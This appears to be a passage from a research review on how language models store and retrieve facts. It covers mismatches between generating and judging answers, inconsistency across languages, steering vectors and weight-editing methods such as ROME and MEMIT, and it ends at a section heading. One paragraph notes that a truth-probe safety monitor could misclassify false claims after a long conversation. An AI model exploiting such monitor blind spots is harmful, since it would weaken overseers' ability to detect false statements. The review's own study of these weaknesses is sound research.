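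This is good evidence that one quantity can summarize how a capable model behaves, but weaker evidence that the network has one store, because several mechanisms that nearly always agreed would produce the same results. The prompts also included the evidence for each case and an instruction to reason in writing before answering, so a model could have written down an estimate and applied the stated rule to it. The study didn't test answering reworded questions about facts learned in training, which is a different task.

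A model's written reasoning can lead it to give inconsistent answers. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning it was continuing. Two runs of the same model can therefore contradict each other even though the weights are identical.

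## Comparing a model's internals when its answers agree and when they conflict

*Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens*, a January 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, describes Anthropic's finding that Claude uses one mechanism to produce the color of a banana and another to judge whether the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* quotes a comparison from that article by Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic. If a book calls pizza the best food on page 5 and pasta the best food on page 17, nobody asks what the book really thinks. Similarly, a model's two contradictory answers may come from two parts that nothing coordinates.

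The Decoder adds that the two banana mechanisms aren't connected to each other. Anthropic's technical account, from July 2025, doesn't go that far.

### How Claude judges a statement about bananas

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, and it answered no when they changed "yellow" to "red". They expected Claude to work out the color of a banana and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of the first step.

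Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs couldn't have settled this, because they took each attention head's pattern as given and so couldn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. A head decides this by giving each earlier position a score, which depends on the vector *q* at the current position, the vector *k* at the earlier one, and the head's own table of weights *W*. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

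*qᵀWk* ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢbⱼ*(*uᵢᵀWvⱼ*)

Here *aᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the strength and direction of a feature at the current position, and *bⱼ* and *vⱼ* are the strength and direction of a feature at the earlier position. If *yellow* has a strength of 2, *banana* has a strength of 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5 for this pair, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the term is −0.5 for *red* and *banana*, that pair subtracts 3 at the same strengths.

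Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads. In the "concordance heads", the banana–yellow pair raised the score and the banana–red pair lowered it, while in the "discordance heads" the effects were reversed. When a concordance head attended to "banana", it helped activate features for plausible properties, which led to "Yes", whereas a discordance head activated features for statements that don't fit, which led to "No".

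The researchers then weakened a *yellow* feature and strengthened a *red* one in the input to these heads, while the question still said "yellow". Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to no. Scaling the output of just one head could also reverse the answer. Turning a no into a yes required a larger change, possibly because several heads check different aspects of a statement and one mismatch is enough to reject it. The same heads helped Claude accept "18+5=23" and reject "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that it had calculated the sum first.

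These interventions are causal evidence about how Claude judges a statement. They provide less evidence about how it produces a color, because the banana experiment traced only the yes/no question. If Claude uses other weights to produce "yellow", the fact may be stored twice, since a head that scores *banana* and *yellow* as a match already contains a record of it. Training could then correct one copy and miss the other, which is one possible source of the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model produces a fact and how well it judges one. But there may be only one copy, because earlier layers might attach color information to the word "banana" and both mechanisms might use it. Kamath and colleagues don't yet know exactly what information the heads pass on from that word.

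### The same fact in a short and a long question

The banana questions ask for different kinds of answer, but a model can also give different answers when only the length of the question changes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) measured this in 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, using 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. Each topic had one long question that asked for five facts and five short questions that asked for the same facts separately. An AI model wrote the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. A second AI model marked the answers and agreed with a human marker on 92% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones.

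Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Virtually every model had an "alignment" of 73–78%, whatever its size. A model's short and long answers count as aligned if both are right or both are wrong, even if they contradict each other. In one example, the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE, and a model that gives "264 to 243 BCE" in one answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the other counts as aligned. Every model had more pairs that were both wrong than both right, so many contradictions like this could be counted as aligned.

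In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. It was also higher after four right answers in a row (57%) than after three wrong ones (24%). This is what ul Islam and colleagues call momentum, and they see errors as compounding, but the same pattern could appear even if no answer affected the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right on half of the topics and 10% on the other half. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly one that the model handles well, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being right, compared with 35% on average.

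The researchers next looked inside four Qwen models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. They chose 240 facts, half of which the model got right in both formats and half in only one. For each token of an answer, they set every attention head and feed-forward block to zero in turn and calculated its importance as

(*s* − *s*′)/*s*

where *s* is the token's raw score in the intact model and *s*′ is its score without the component. Starting with the most important component, they added others until the set recovered at least 90% of *s*. To compare answers of several tokens, they matched the tokens of the short answer with those of the long one in the way that gave the highest total similarity.

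The overlap between the two sets, calculated as in Han and colleagues' study, averaged 0.316 for facts the model got right both times and 0.272 for the others. If the two sets were the same size, they would share about 48% of their components in the first case and 43% in the second. A simple classifier used six measures of similarity to predict the kind of pair, with an accuracy of 76% according to the detailed results and 78% according to the paper's summary, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful single measure was whether the attention heads had the same order of importance both times.

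The overlap may reflect correctness instead of agreement, because every conflicting pair in this comparison contains a wrong answer and no agreeing pair does. A well-known fact, for example, might produce a strong, stable pattern of activity in any context. The two answers in a conflicting pair also consist of different words, and the components that promote "1879" may differ from those that promote "1880" even if both answers come from the same store. Conflicting facts may also have come more often from the end of the long answers, where accuracy was lowest. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that models contradict themselves when they use different mechanisms.

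A fairer comparison would include facts that the model gets wrong twice, and check whether overlap is higher when it repeats the same mistake than when it makes two different ones. Ul Islam and colleagues left these cases out of this part of the study. Ablations are interventions, but the researchers used them only to rank components. They didn't make the two mechanisms more alike and test whether the answers then agreed, so the link between overlap and agreement is a correlation.

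### Why the language of the question matters

Researchers have come closer to finding the causes of inconsistent answers by studying models that answer the same question differently in different languages. For example, Meta's LLaMA2 answered "Toronto" when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) found that the correct answer, "Ottawa", was present in English in the model's middle layers.

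They found it with a method called the logit lens, which takes the vector from a middle layer and multiplies it by the model's final weight table, as if the model had to answer immediately. This ranks all possible next tokens at each layer. Wang and colleagues applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and to BLOOM, a smaller model trained on a more even mix of languages. Their questions covered 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for LLaMA2 and seven for BLOOM.

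In LLaMA2, the correct answer began to rise in the rankings around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From about layer 28, the English version fell while the other kept rising. To find out what the languages shared before that point, the researchers compared the vectors for pairs of questions in different languages. The vectors diverged around layer 9 when the questions were about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, and around layer 12 when they were about the capitals of two different countries. When the two questions had the same meaning, the vectors stayed similar until about layer 28, even for languages as different as English and Arabic. The model therefore seems to identify the relation first, then find the answer in a form that depends little on the language, and finally put it into words. The middle layers of LLaMA2 mostly gave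 English words, while BLOOM's gave words from several languages. The shared stage is consistent with the multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When LLaMA2 or BLOOM gave a wrong answer, the right one usually still rose in the ranking in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it near the end. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a second point of failure in Llama 3.2 3B, which got 21.3% of answers right when tested in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer reached the top of the ranking around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never reached the top.

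The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues sought the cause of inconsistency, so they focused on facts the model got right in English. Lu and colleagues counted every error, and some of their 78.3% are probably facts the model would also get wrong in English, which involve no contradiction between languages.

Both results are consistent with a single store that several routes lead into and out of. A question in Korean may fail to reach the store, or the model may retrieve the answer but fail to output it. But the logit lens only observes activity, and it can only detect information in a form that the final weight table can decode. To show that these steps cause the errors, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answers change.

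### Repairing the route to the answer

Wang and colleagues bypassed the last layers with a single linear step, *Wh* + *b*, which estimates the final layer's vector from a late layer's vector *h*. They fitted a matrix *W* and a vector *b* for each language, using only facts the model already got right. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples raised LLaMA2's accuracy to 72.3% and lowered BLOOM's to 31.7%.

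The shortcut also improved consistency between languages, but Wang and colleagues define consistency as the number of facts the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. This score rises with accuracy even if nothing else changes. If a model gets 70% of the facts right in each of two languages and its errors are independent, its consistency is 0.49/0.91, or 54%. At 76% accuracy, it is 61%. The score also doesn't count making the same mistake in both languages as consistent, although it would be in the ordinary sense.

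Lu and colleagues observed that their model could translate better than its answers suggested. It translated an English answer correctly 56.1% of the time when they supplied the answer, but only 39.6% of the time when it had found the answer itself while responding to a question. Most of the translation took place in layers 22 to 27 in both cases, but the neurons' activity was only partly alike, averaging 0.5 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern. The model thus appears to translate in two partly different ways, which is a mild form of fractured representation.

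To move the model toward the better route, they took its average activation vector over many translation prompts and subtracted its average over many factual questions. They added the difference to the running sum at layer 21 whenever the model answered a question. The share of correct English answers that the model converted properly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, and the neurons' activity became more like their activity during translation.

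To address the earlier failure, Lu and colleagues made a second vector by averaging the activations from prompts that began with five solved examples, and added it at layer 3. The right English answer then appeared more often in the middle layers. With both vectors, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest score. Putting five solved examples in the prompt still worked better than adding the second vector.

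These are causal tests, since changing the late layers changed the answers. Neither the shortcut nor the vectors contained the particular facts, so the models must already have had them. The tests are weaker evidence that the missing signal normally causes the errors, because a strong enough intervention could also compensate for a fault elsewhere. Lu and colleagues tested only one model, a small one.

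### Matching names across languages

A model might fail to recall a fact in Japanese only because it doesn't connect the Japanese name for a country with the English one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 12 models and 17 languages in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They asked each model to translate the names in every fact, such as "France" and "Paris", and compared its success with its consistency, defined as in *Lost in Multilinguality*. Across the 136 language pairs, the correlation between translation success and consistency was above 0.7 for the subject of the fact and above 0.5 for the answer.

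Correlations like these would appear even if names played no special role, because a model that has seen little Hebrew will probably be worse at both Hebrew names and Hebrew facts. Results for individual facts are more informative. When a model couldn't translate either name in either direction, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. But large multilingual models rarely have this problem. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one name in at least one direction for more than 99% of the facts, yet it got only 64% of them right in both languages. Being able to translate at least one name therefore seems close to necessary for getting a fact right in both languages, but far from sufficient.

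Liu and colleagues also added the English name in brackets after the original one, so that a Japanese question about France also contained the word "France". The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% | 31% | 27% | 28% |
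| OLMo 2 13B | 43% | 56% | 39% | 55% |

The smallest multilingual model gained the most, but among the OLMo models, which learned mainly from English text, the largest gained the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger OLMo models have plenty of knowledge in English that is hard to retrieve through other languages. The experiment shows that adding the name improves answers, which fits the idea that the problem is partly one of retrieving stored knowledge. But an English word may also help in other ways, for instance by making the model treat the whole question more like an English one.

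### Steering a model toward another language's answers

A model's answers can differ between languages without contradicting each other. For example, a model might call someone with two nationalities German when asked in German and American when asked in English, and both answers would be true. Manev (2026) studied many such facts in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*. Manev asked four models each question repeatedly in six languages and measured the distance between the answers on a scale from 0, for the same answers in the same proportions, to 1, for no answers in common. The average was 0.13 for capitals, which seldom have more than one right answer, and 0.41 for people's occupations, which often do.

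In a July 2026 experiment, Manev tried three ways to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The first was a persona prompt, which told the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant group. For the second, called steering, Manev paired answers the model preferred in English with ones it preferred in the other language, computed a vector from the difference in activations, and added that vector while the model answered. The third was to train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to make the model prefer the second answer in each pair. The table shows the distance between the English answers and those in the other language for the set of pairs that gave the most reliable effects.

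| Method | German | Spanish | Bulgarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.466 | 0.583 |
| Persona prompt | 0.396 | 0.411 | 0.490 |
| Steering | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.504 |
| Adapter | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.501 |

All the German and Bulgarian improvements were statistically significant, but none of the Spanish ones were. Steering also had the worst side effects. With one set of pairs, the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 subjects that had needed no correction and improved them for only 36. On separate questions about everyday culture, the persona prompt raised the share of answers typical of the other country from 33% to 86%, while steering and the adapter left it almost unchanged.

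Steering changed Gemma's answers without adding any facts, which shows that the model already had the other answers available and that its internal activity affects which one it gives. Manev concludes that the differences between languages come at least partly from how the model selects an answer, not from missing knowledge. The success of the persona prompt supports this, although the prompt may have led the model to guess what a German would say instead of answering the question. The experiment also doesn't show that the steering vector matches whatever makes the answers differ without steering.

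### When a conversation changes what the model marks as true

A model can reverse its answer within a single conversation, with no change in language or wording. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of Google's Gemma 3 27B during such reversals. They gave the model yes/no questions, added "Yes" or "No" as its reply, and recorded the activation vector at that word. They trained a classifier on these vectors to find a direction that separated true replies from false ones.

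The classifier gives every reply a score *φ*, which is higher the more the vector resembles those of true replies. For each question, the margin is

*φ*(right reply) − *φ*(wrong reply)

and the researchers added up the margins for a whole set of questions. If the right reply scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores later change to −0.5 and 1.5, it is −2, which means that the false reply now looks truer to the classifier than the true one.

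When Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the margin along their first direction became negative for ordinary science questions. The direction had probably tracked which reply was expected, not which was true. They therefore trained a new classifier on examples with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that its direction had to mark truth in both cases.

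They then inserted a long conversation before each question. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in the same way:

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
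|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% right | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

For the consciousness questions, the researchers took it as fact that Gemma has no subjective experience, which some philosophers would dispute. They included the chakra conversation partly because its right answers are less ambiguous.

The general questions kept their positive margin, so the direction itself hadn't reversed. Only the margin for replies about the topic under discussion had flipped. A safety monitor that used this direction to detect false statements would work on science questions but classify the model's claims about chakras as true. The result also counts against uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein's condition that a model should represent truth the same way across subjects.

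Scripts from other sources had much the same effect as conversations Gemma wrote itself. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. It changed much less after a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs. If so, the original information may still be intact, and the model contradicts itself because it answers as different characters. The shift was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

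The researchers controlled the conversations, so the experiment shows that a conversation can cause the internal shift. It doesn't show that the shift causes the false answers, because they recorded each vector after the answer was in the text. In separate tests, they steered the model before it answered, and the same steering sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A vector that corrects a model's answers at the start of a conversation could therefore make them worse later.

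## Asking for a fact, checking it and changing it

Nobody knows how often a given fact appeared in a language model's training data, or in what form. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching a model a fact themselves, or by changing one, and then asking about it in different ways. If the model stores the fact in a single place, changing it there should affect both the answers the model produces and its judgments of whether a given answer is correct.

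### Producing an answer and approving it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (2023) to introduce the first broad measurement of such mismatches. They asked models to answer questions in six kinds of task and then to judge their own answers. A model that approved everything would have looked perfectly consistent, so in some tasks they also asked it for a deliberately wrong answer, which it should then reject. In others, they showed the model its answer and an alternative in random order. Random guessing would score 50% for consistency.

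GPT-4, then the strongest model, was consistent 76% of the time overall. It scored 95% on trivia questions and 76% on arithmetic. Alpaca-30B, an open model, was consistent 60% of the time. Li and colleagues then collected Alpaca's answers and judgments, removed the pairs that conflicted, and trained the model on the rest. Its consistency rose to 93%. Its answers and judgments also became more accurate on average, although the training could have made it repeat its mistakes more consistently instead.

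### Training the two to agree

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard. A model should judge answers consistently even when it is unlikely to produce them, so they compared two scores for every candidate answer:

*l*_G = log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

*l*_V = log[*P*(yes)/*P*(no)]

Here *p* is the probability that the model begins its answer with the candidate's first token. The second line uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked to judge the candidate. The generation-verification gap is small if the two scores are highly correlated, but they often weren't. For example, Gemma 2 2B's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

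Their training method, RankAlign, takes two candidates and pushes the model to rank them the same way when judging as it does when producing. The loss is

*L* = −log *σ*(*u*₁ − *u*₂)

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), *u*₁ is the log probability of "yes" for the candidate the model is more likely to produce, and *u*₂ is the same for the other candidate. If the model says yes to the first with probability 0.6 and to the second with probability 0.9, the loss is 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 0.51.

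The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. A correlation of 100 is perfect, and the correlations for the last two tasks cover only correct answers. The production score gives a right answer 100 points if it is the model's first choice, 50 if it is the second, 33 if it is the third, and so on.

| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Production score before | Production score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
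| Naming a word's category | 76.4 | 94.2 | 19.4 | 22.1 |
| Finding a synonym | 58.4 | 76.6 | 17.9 | Below 1 |
| Completing a passage | 6.1 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 52.9 |
| Trivia | 19.4 | 56.8 | 52.8 | 9.6 |

The four correlations rose by an average of 31.8 points, which Rodriguez and colleagues report as closing the gap by 31.8%. On trivia, though, the model became more consistent partly because it got much worse at answering. The production scores of the Llama models they tested on the last two tasks changed little, so this decline isn't inevitable.

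RankAlign adjusts the weights of an ordinary transformer and adds no modules, so a model can become more consistent without a new architecture. The correlation for categories also rose from 75.9 to 93.3 on words that weren't in the training data, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of matching scores. Transfer between tasks was less reliable. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on trivia by 19.7 points, but training it on trivia lowered its correlation on categories by 20.3.

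Rodriguez and colleagues didn't look inside the trained models, and they leave the cause of the gap to future work. Training may have led the models to answer both kinds of question from one store, or it may have made one mechanism imitate another. In the second case there would still be two stores, which could become inconsistent again with further training.

### Teaching models invented facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracks individual facts from when a model is first trained on them. It distinguishes the gap between producing and checking a fact from the gap for calculations, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one even if nothing is missing from memory. To study facts alone, the researchers invented 150, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They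 trained eight models on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The researchers tested the models with question forms that never appeared in training. They asked for the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and proposed a wrong cure that the model should reject. They asked each yes-or-no question in two versions, "is the answer correct?" and "is the answer incorrect?", so a tendency to say yes wouldn't raise a model's score. They also checked whether models started naming Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria and other real diseases. Performance on these control questions hardly changed.

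All eight models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. For part of the training, a model could judge well above chance while producing almost no right answers. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed for the smaller Phi-4. The training loss fell steadily, so a developer watching only the loss wouldn't have seen the gap open or close.

Next, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off much higher. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the facts kept more of the ability to judge them.

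In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models began producing the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Such a model would give the new answer if a user asked for the cure, but would also confirm the old answer if asked whether it was right.

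### One store could behave this way

A single store could produce all three results, because producing an answer is harder than accepting one. The results therefore don't establish that there are two stores, although Kamath and colleagues' finding that Claude judges a statement about bananas without clearly recalling the color first may suggest it.

Suppose a model has one list of strengths linking the disease to possible cures. It accepts any cure with a strength above 2. To name a cure, it picks from the whole list with probability proportional to *e*^strength, and 1,000 other names on the list have strength 0.

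| Stage | Strength of old answer | Strength of new answer | Chance of producing each | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in learning | 2.5 | 0 | Old 1% | Old |
| Fully learned | 8 | 0 | Old 75% | Old |
| After unrelated training | 4 | 0 | Old 5% | Old |
| After the update | 6 | 9 | Old 4%, new 85% | Both |

The ability to judge whether a fact is correct appears before the ability to state it and lasts longer, but the old answer is still judged correct after the fact is changed. This happens even though both kinds of question are answered from the same list. Two separate stores could also explain the data, for example if facts entered the one used for judging faster and were lost from it more slowly. Davidson and colleagues measured only the models' answers and suggest using their setup to study the mechanisms.

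### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave similarly, using the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families and facts from 2002 to 2024. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily; NBA basketball scores, which get less coverage; and winning lottery numbers, which get very little. The models could neither produce nor judge the facts with the least coverage. They began to judge facts that had more coverage, and could both produce and judge those with the most.

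For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks GPT-5.4 to confirm their version. If the two judgments are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2%, both in 10% and neither in 18%.

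The averages over all three datasets are weaker evidence of a gap, because guessing gets half the judging questions right and almost none of the other questions. A model that knew 45% of the facts and guessed the rest would score 45% + 55%/2 = 72.5% on judging. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each model.

| Model | Produces the fact | Judges it correctly | Expected from knowing and guessing |
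|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, but guessing alone would produce that pattern. The basketball result is better evidence, since a model that had learned 50% of the scores and guessed the rest would get 75% right, whereas GPT-5.4 got 84% right. Partial knowledge may still have helped, because the wrong scores differed from the right ones by up to ten points. A model that had learned only the approximate score of a game could reject some of them without being able to give the exact result.

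GPT-5.4 recalled 45% of the facts at both low and medium reasoning effort. At medium effort, it accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%).

The researchers used a fourth dataset, the weekly Billboard song chart, to test whether models keep old answers. They asked whether a given song had held a given rank in a given week. Models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten, and the effect was greatest for songs one week away. GPT-5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones, as one would expect if old answers survive an update. Gemini 3 Flash confused earlier and later weeks about equally, which looks more like uncertainty about dates.

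### Rewriting one layer

Researchers can also change a fact without further training by editing the weights directly. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, along with a way to find where a model recalls a fact.

That technique, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which in one model cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one place, and the researchers measure how much of the lost probability returns. In GPT-2 XL, the activations that mattered most were those of the middle-layer feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's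 name.

Meng and colleagues treated the second weight table in such a block, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", and the value *Wk* is what the block adds to the running sum. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a value *v*₁ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output. They then changed the table so that the subject's key, *k*₁, gives that value:

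*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

*C* describes which directions keys usually occupy, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added table has rank one, which means that it can change the output in only one direction. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁. For another key *k*₂, the output moves by the same vector multiplied by

(*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₂) / (*k*₁ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*₁)

If *C* had no effect and the two keys had length one and an overlap of 0.1, the second subject would receive 10% of the change meant for the Space Needle. The same interference occurs when a distributed network learns by gradient descent. *C* reduces interference by steering the edit away from directions that many other keys use.

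ROME got GPT-2 XL to produce the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in one test. Meng and colleagues took its success as evidence that factual associations correspond to localized computations that researchers can edit.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. ROME normally edits layer 6, but causal tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 were slightly less successful for facts traced more strongly to that layer (a correlation of −0.13). They should have been more successful if editing works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it. In most other layers, the correlation between tracing and success was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding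 the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These correlations would have been low in any case, because ROME raised the new answer's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount, on average, in every tested layer except the last. That left little variation in success for tracing to predict. The high success rate is also a problem for the localized view, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. All the blocks add to the same running sum, so an edit may leave the old fact intact and add a signal that outweighs it.

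In newer work, too, tracing gives only a rough guide to where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary models with ones that fill in masked words in any order. In both, the best place to edit was in the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject. These layers only partly overlapped with the ones that tracing identified, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying edits and measuring the results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to a different layer (12, 16 or 20) for each of three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The model may use different mechanisms for different wordings, or tracing may be too imprecise to pick out a single layer.

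*Moir* (2026) notes that the weights tracing identifies for a fact also serve other functions, so changing them to add a fact can damage the model's other abilities. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, tries to prevent this by allowing only changes that leave outputs unchanged for a large sample of other keys.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Most tests of editing ask the model to complete the edited sentence or a paraphrase of it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked edited models to judge whether the new statement was true. They used nine methods to make 2,000 edits to each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and repeated this with four datasets. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits several layers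 and many facts at once.

| Dataset | Produces the new answer | Judges the new answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| ZsRE | 96.5% | 48.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 13.6% |
| MQuAKE | 69.9% | 14.9% |

This is the opposite of what Davidson and colleagues found. Models that learned from sentences could judge a fact before they could produce it, while models with edited weights could often produce a fact that they judged false. In the toy model with one list of strengths, an answer strong enough to produce reliably is always strong enough to accept, so that model can't explain both results. Producing and judging must differ in more than how strong a link they require. They could use separate stores, or reach one store by different routes, and the edit may affect only one route.

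Edited models also often ignored the word "not". In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of the Multi-CounterFact edits, but the model gave the same answer 69.4% of the time after a negated prompt such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The position of the edit helps explain this. ROME and MEMIT change the output at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed "not". Later layers have to account for the word, and a strong enough signal for the new answer, "English", may outweigh it. Unedited models can overlook "not" too, so the fairest comparison would be with negated sentences about facts from ordinary training.

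The success rates may also overstate performance in practice. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which success fell sharply under conditions closer to everyday use.

### Linked facts

If Lionel Messi moves from Barcelona to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test whether edits carry over to such linked facts. Edits often failed to do so, and *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the success rate below 50% for methods that change the weights. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

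Later methods have improved on some questions but not others. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of the same name, reports these scores for 100 edits about well-known subjects:

| Type of question | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, different name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Logical consequence of the new fact | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Two-step question that continues from the new answer | 48% | 50% | 26% |
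| Two-step question that starts from another subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Facts that should stay the same | 100% | 100% | 7% |

MEMIT's last score suggests that it damaged the model more widely, so its other failures reveal little about how the model links facts. AlphaEdit and SUIT are more informative because they missed most of the edit's logical consequences even though they preserved other facts and the edit still worked when the subject went by a different name. A model may also answer a linked question correctly without reasoning. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a second network to make edits spread, points out that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying the new answer.

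A model may store linked facts separately, such as Messi's club and Messi's league, so an edit to one need not change the other. A failure on a linked fact therefore doesn't mean that the model has several stores for the edited fact. Meng and colleagues noted that even a fact and its reverse, such as "the Space Needle is the landmark of Seattle" and "the landmark of Seattle is the Space Needle", need separate edits. Evidence against a single store comes from cases where a model produces the new answer but rejects it when someone else states it.

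### Data that never retract the old fact

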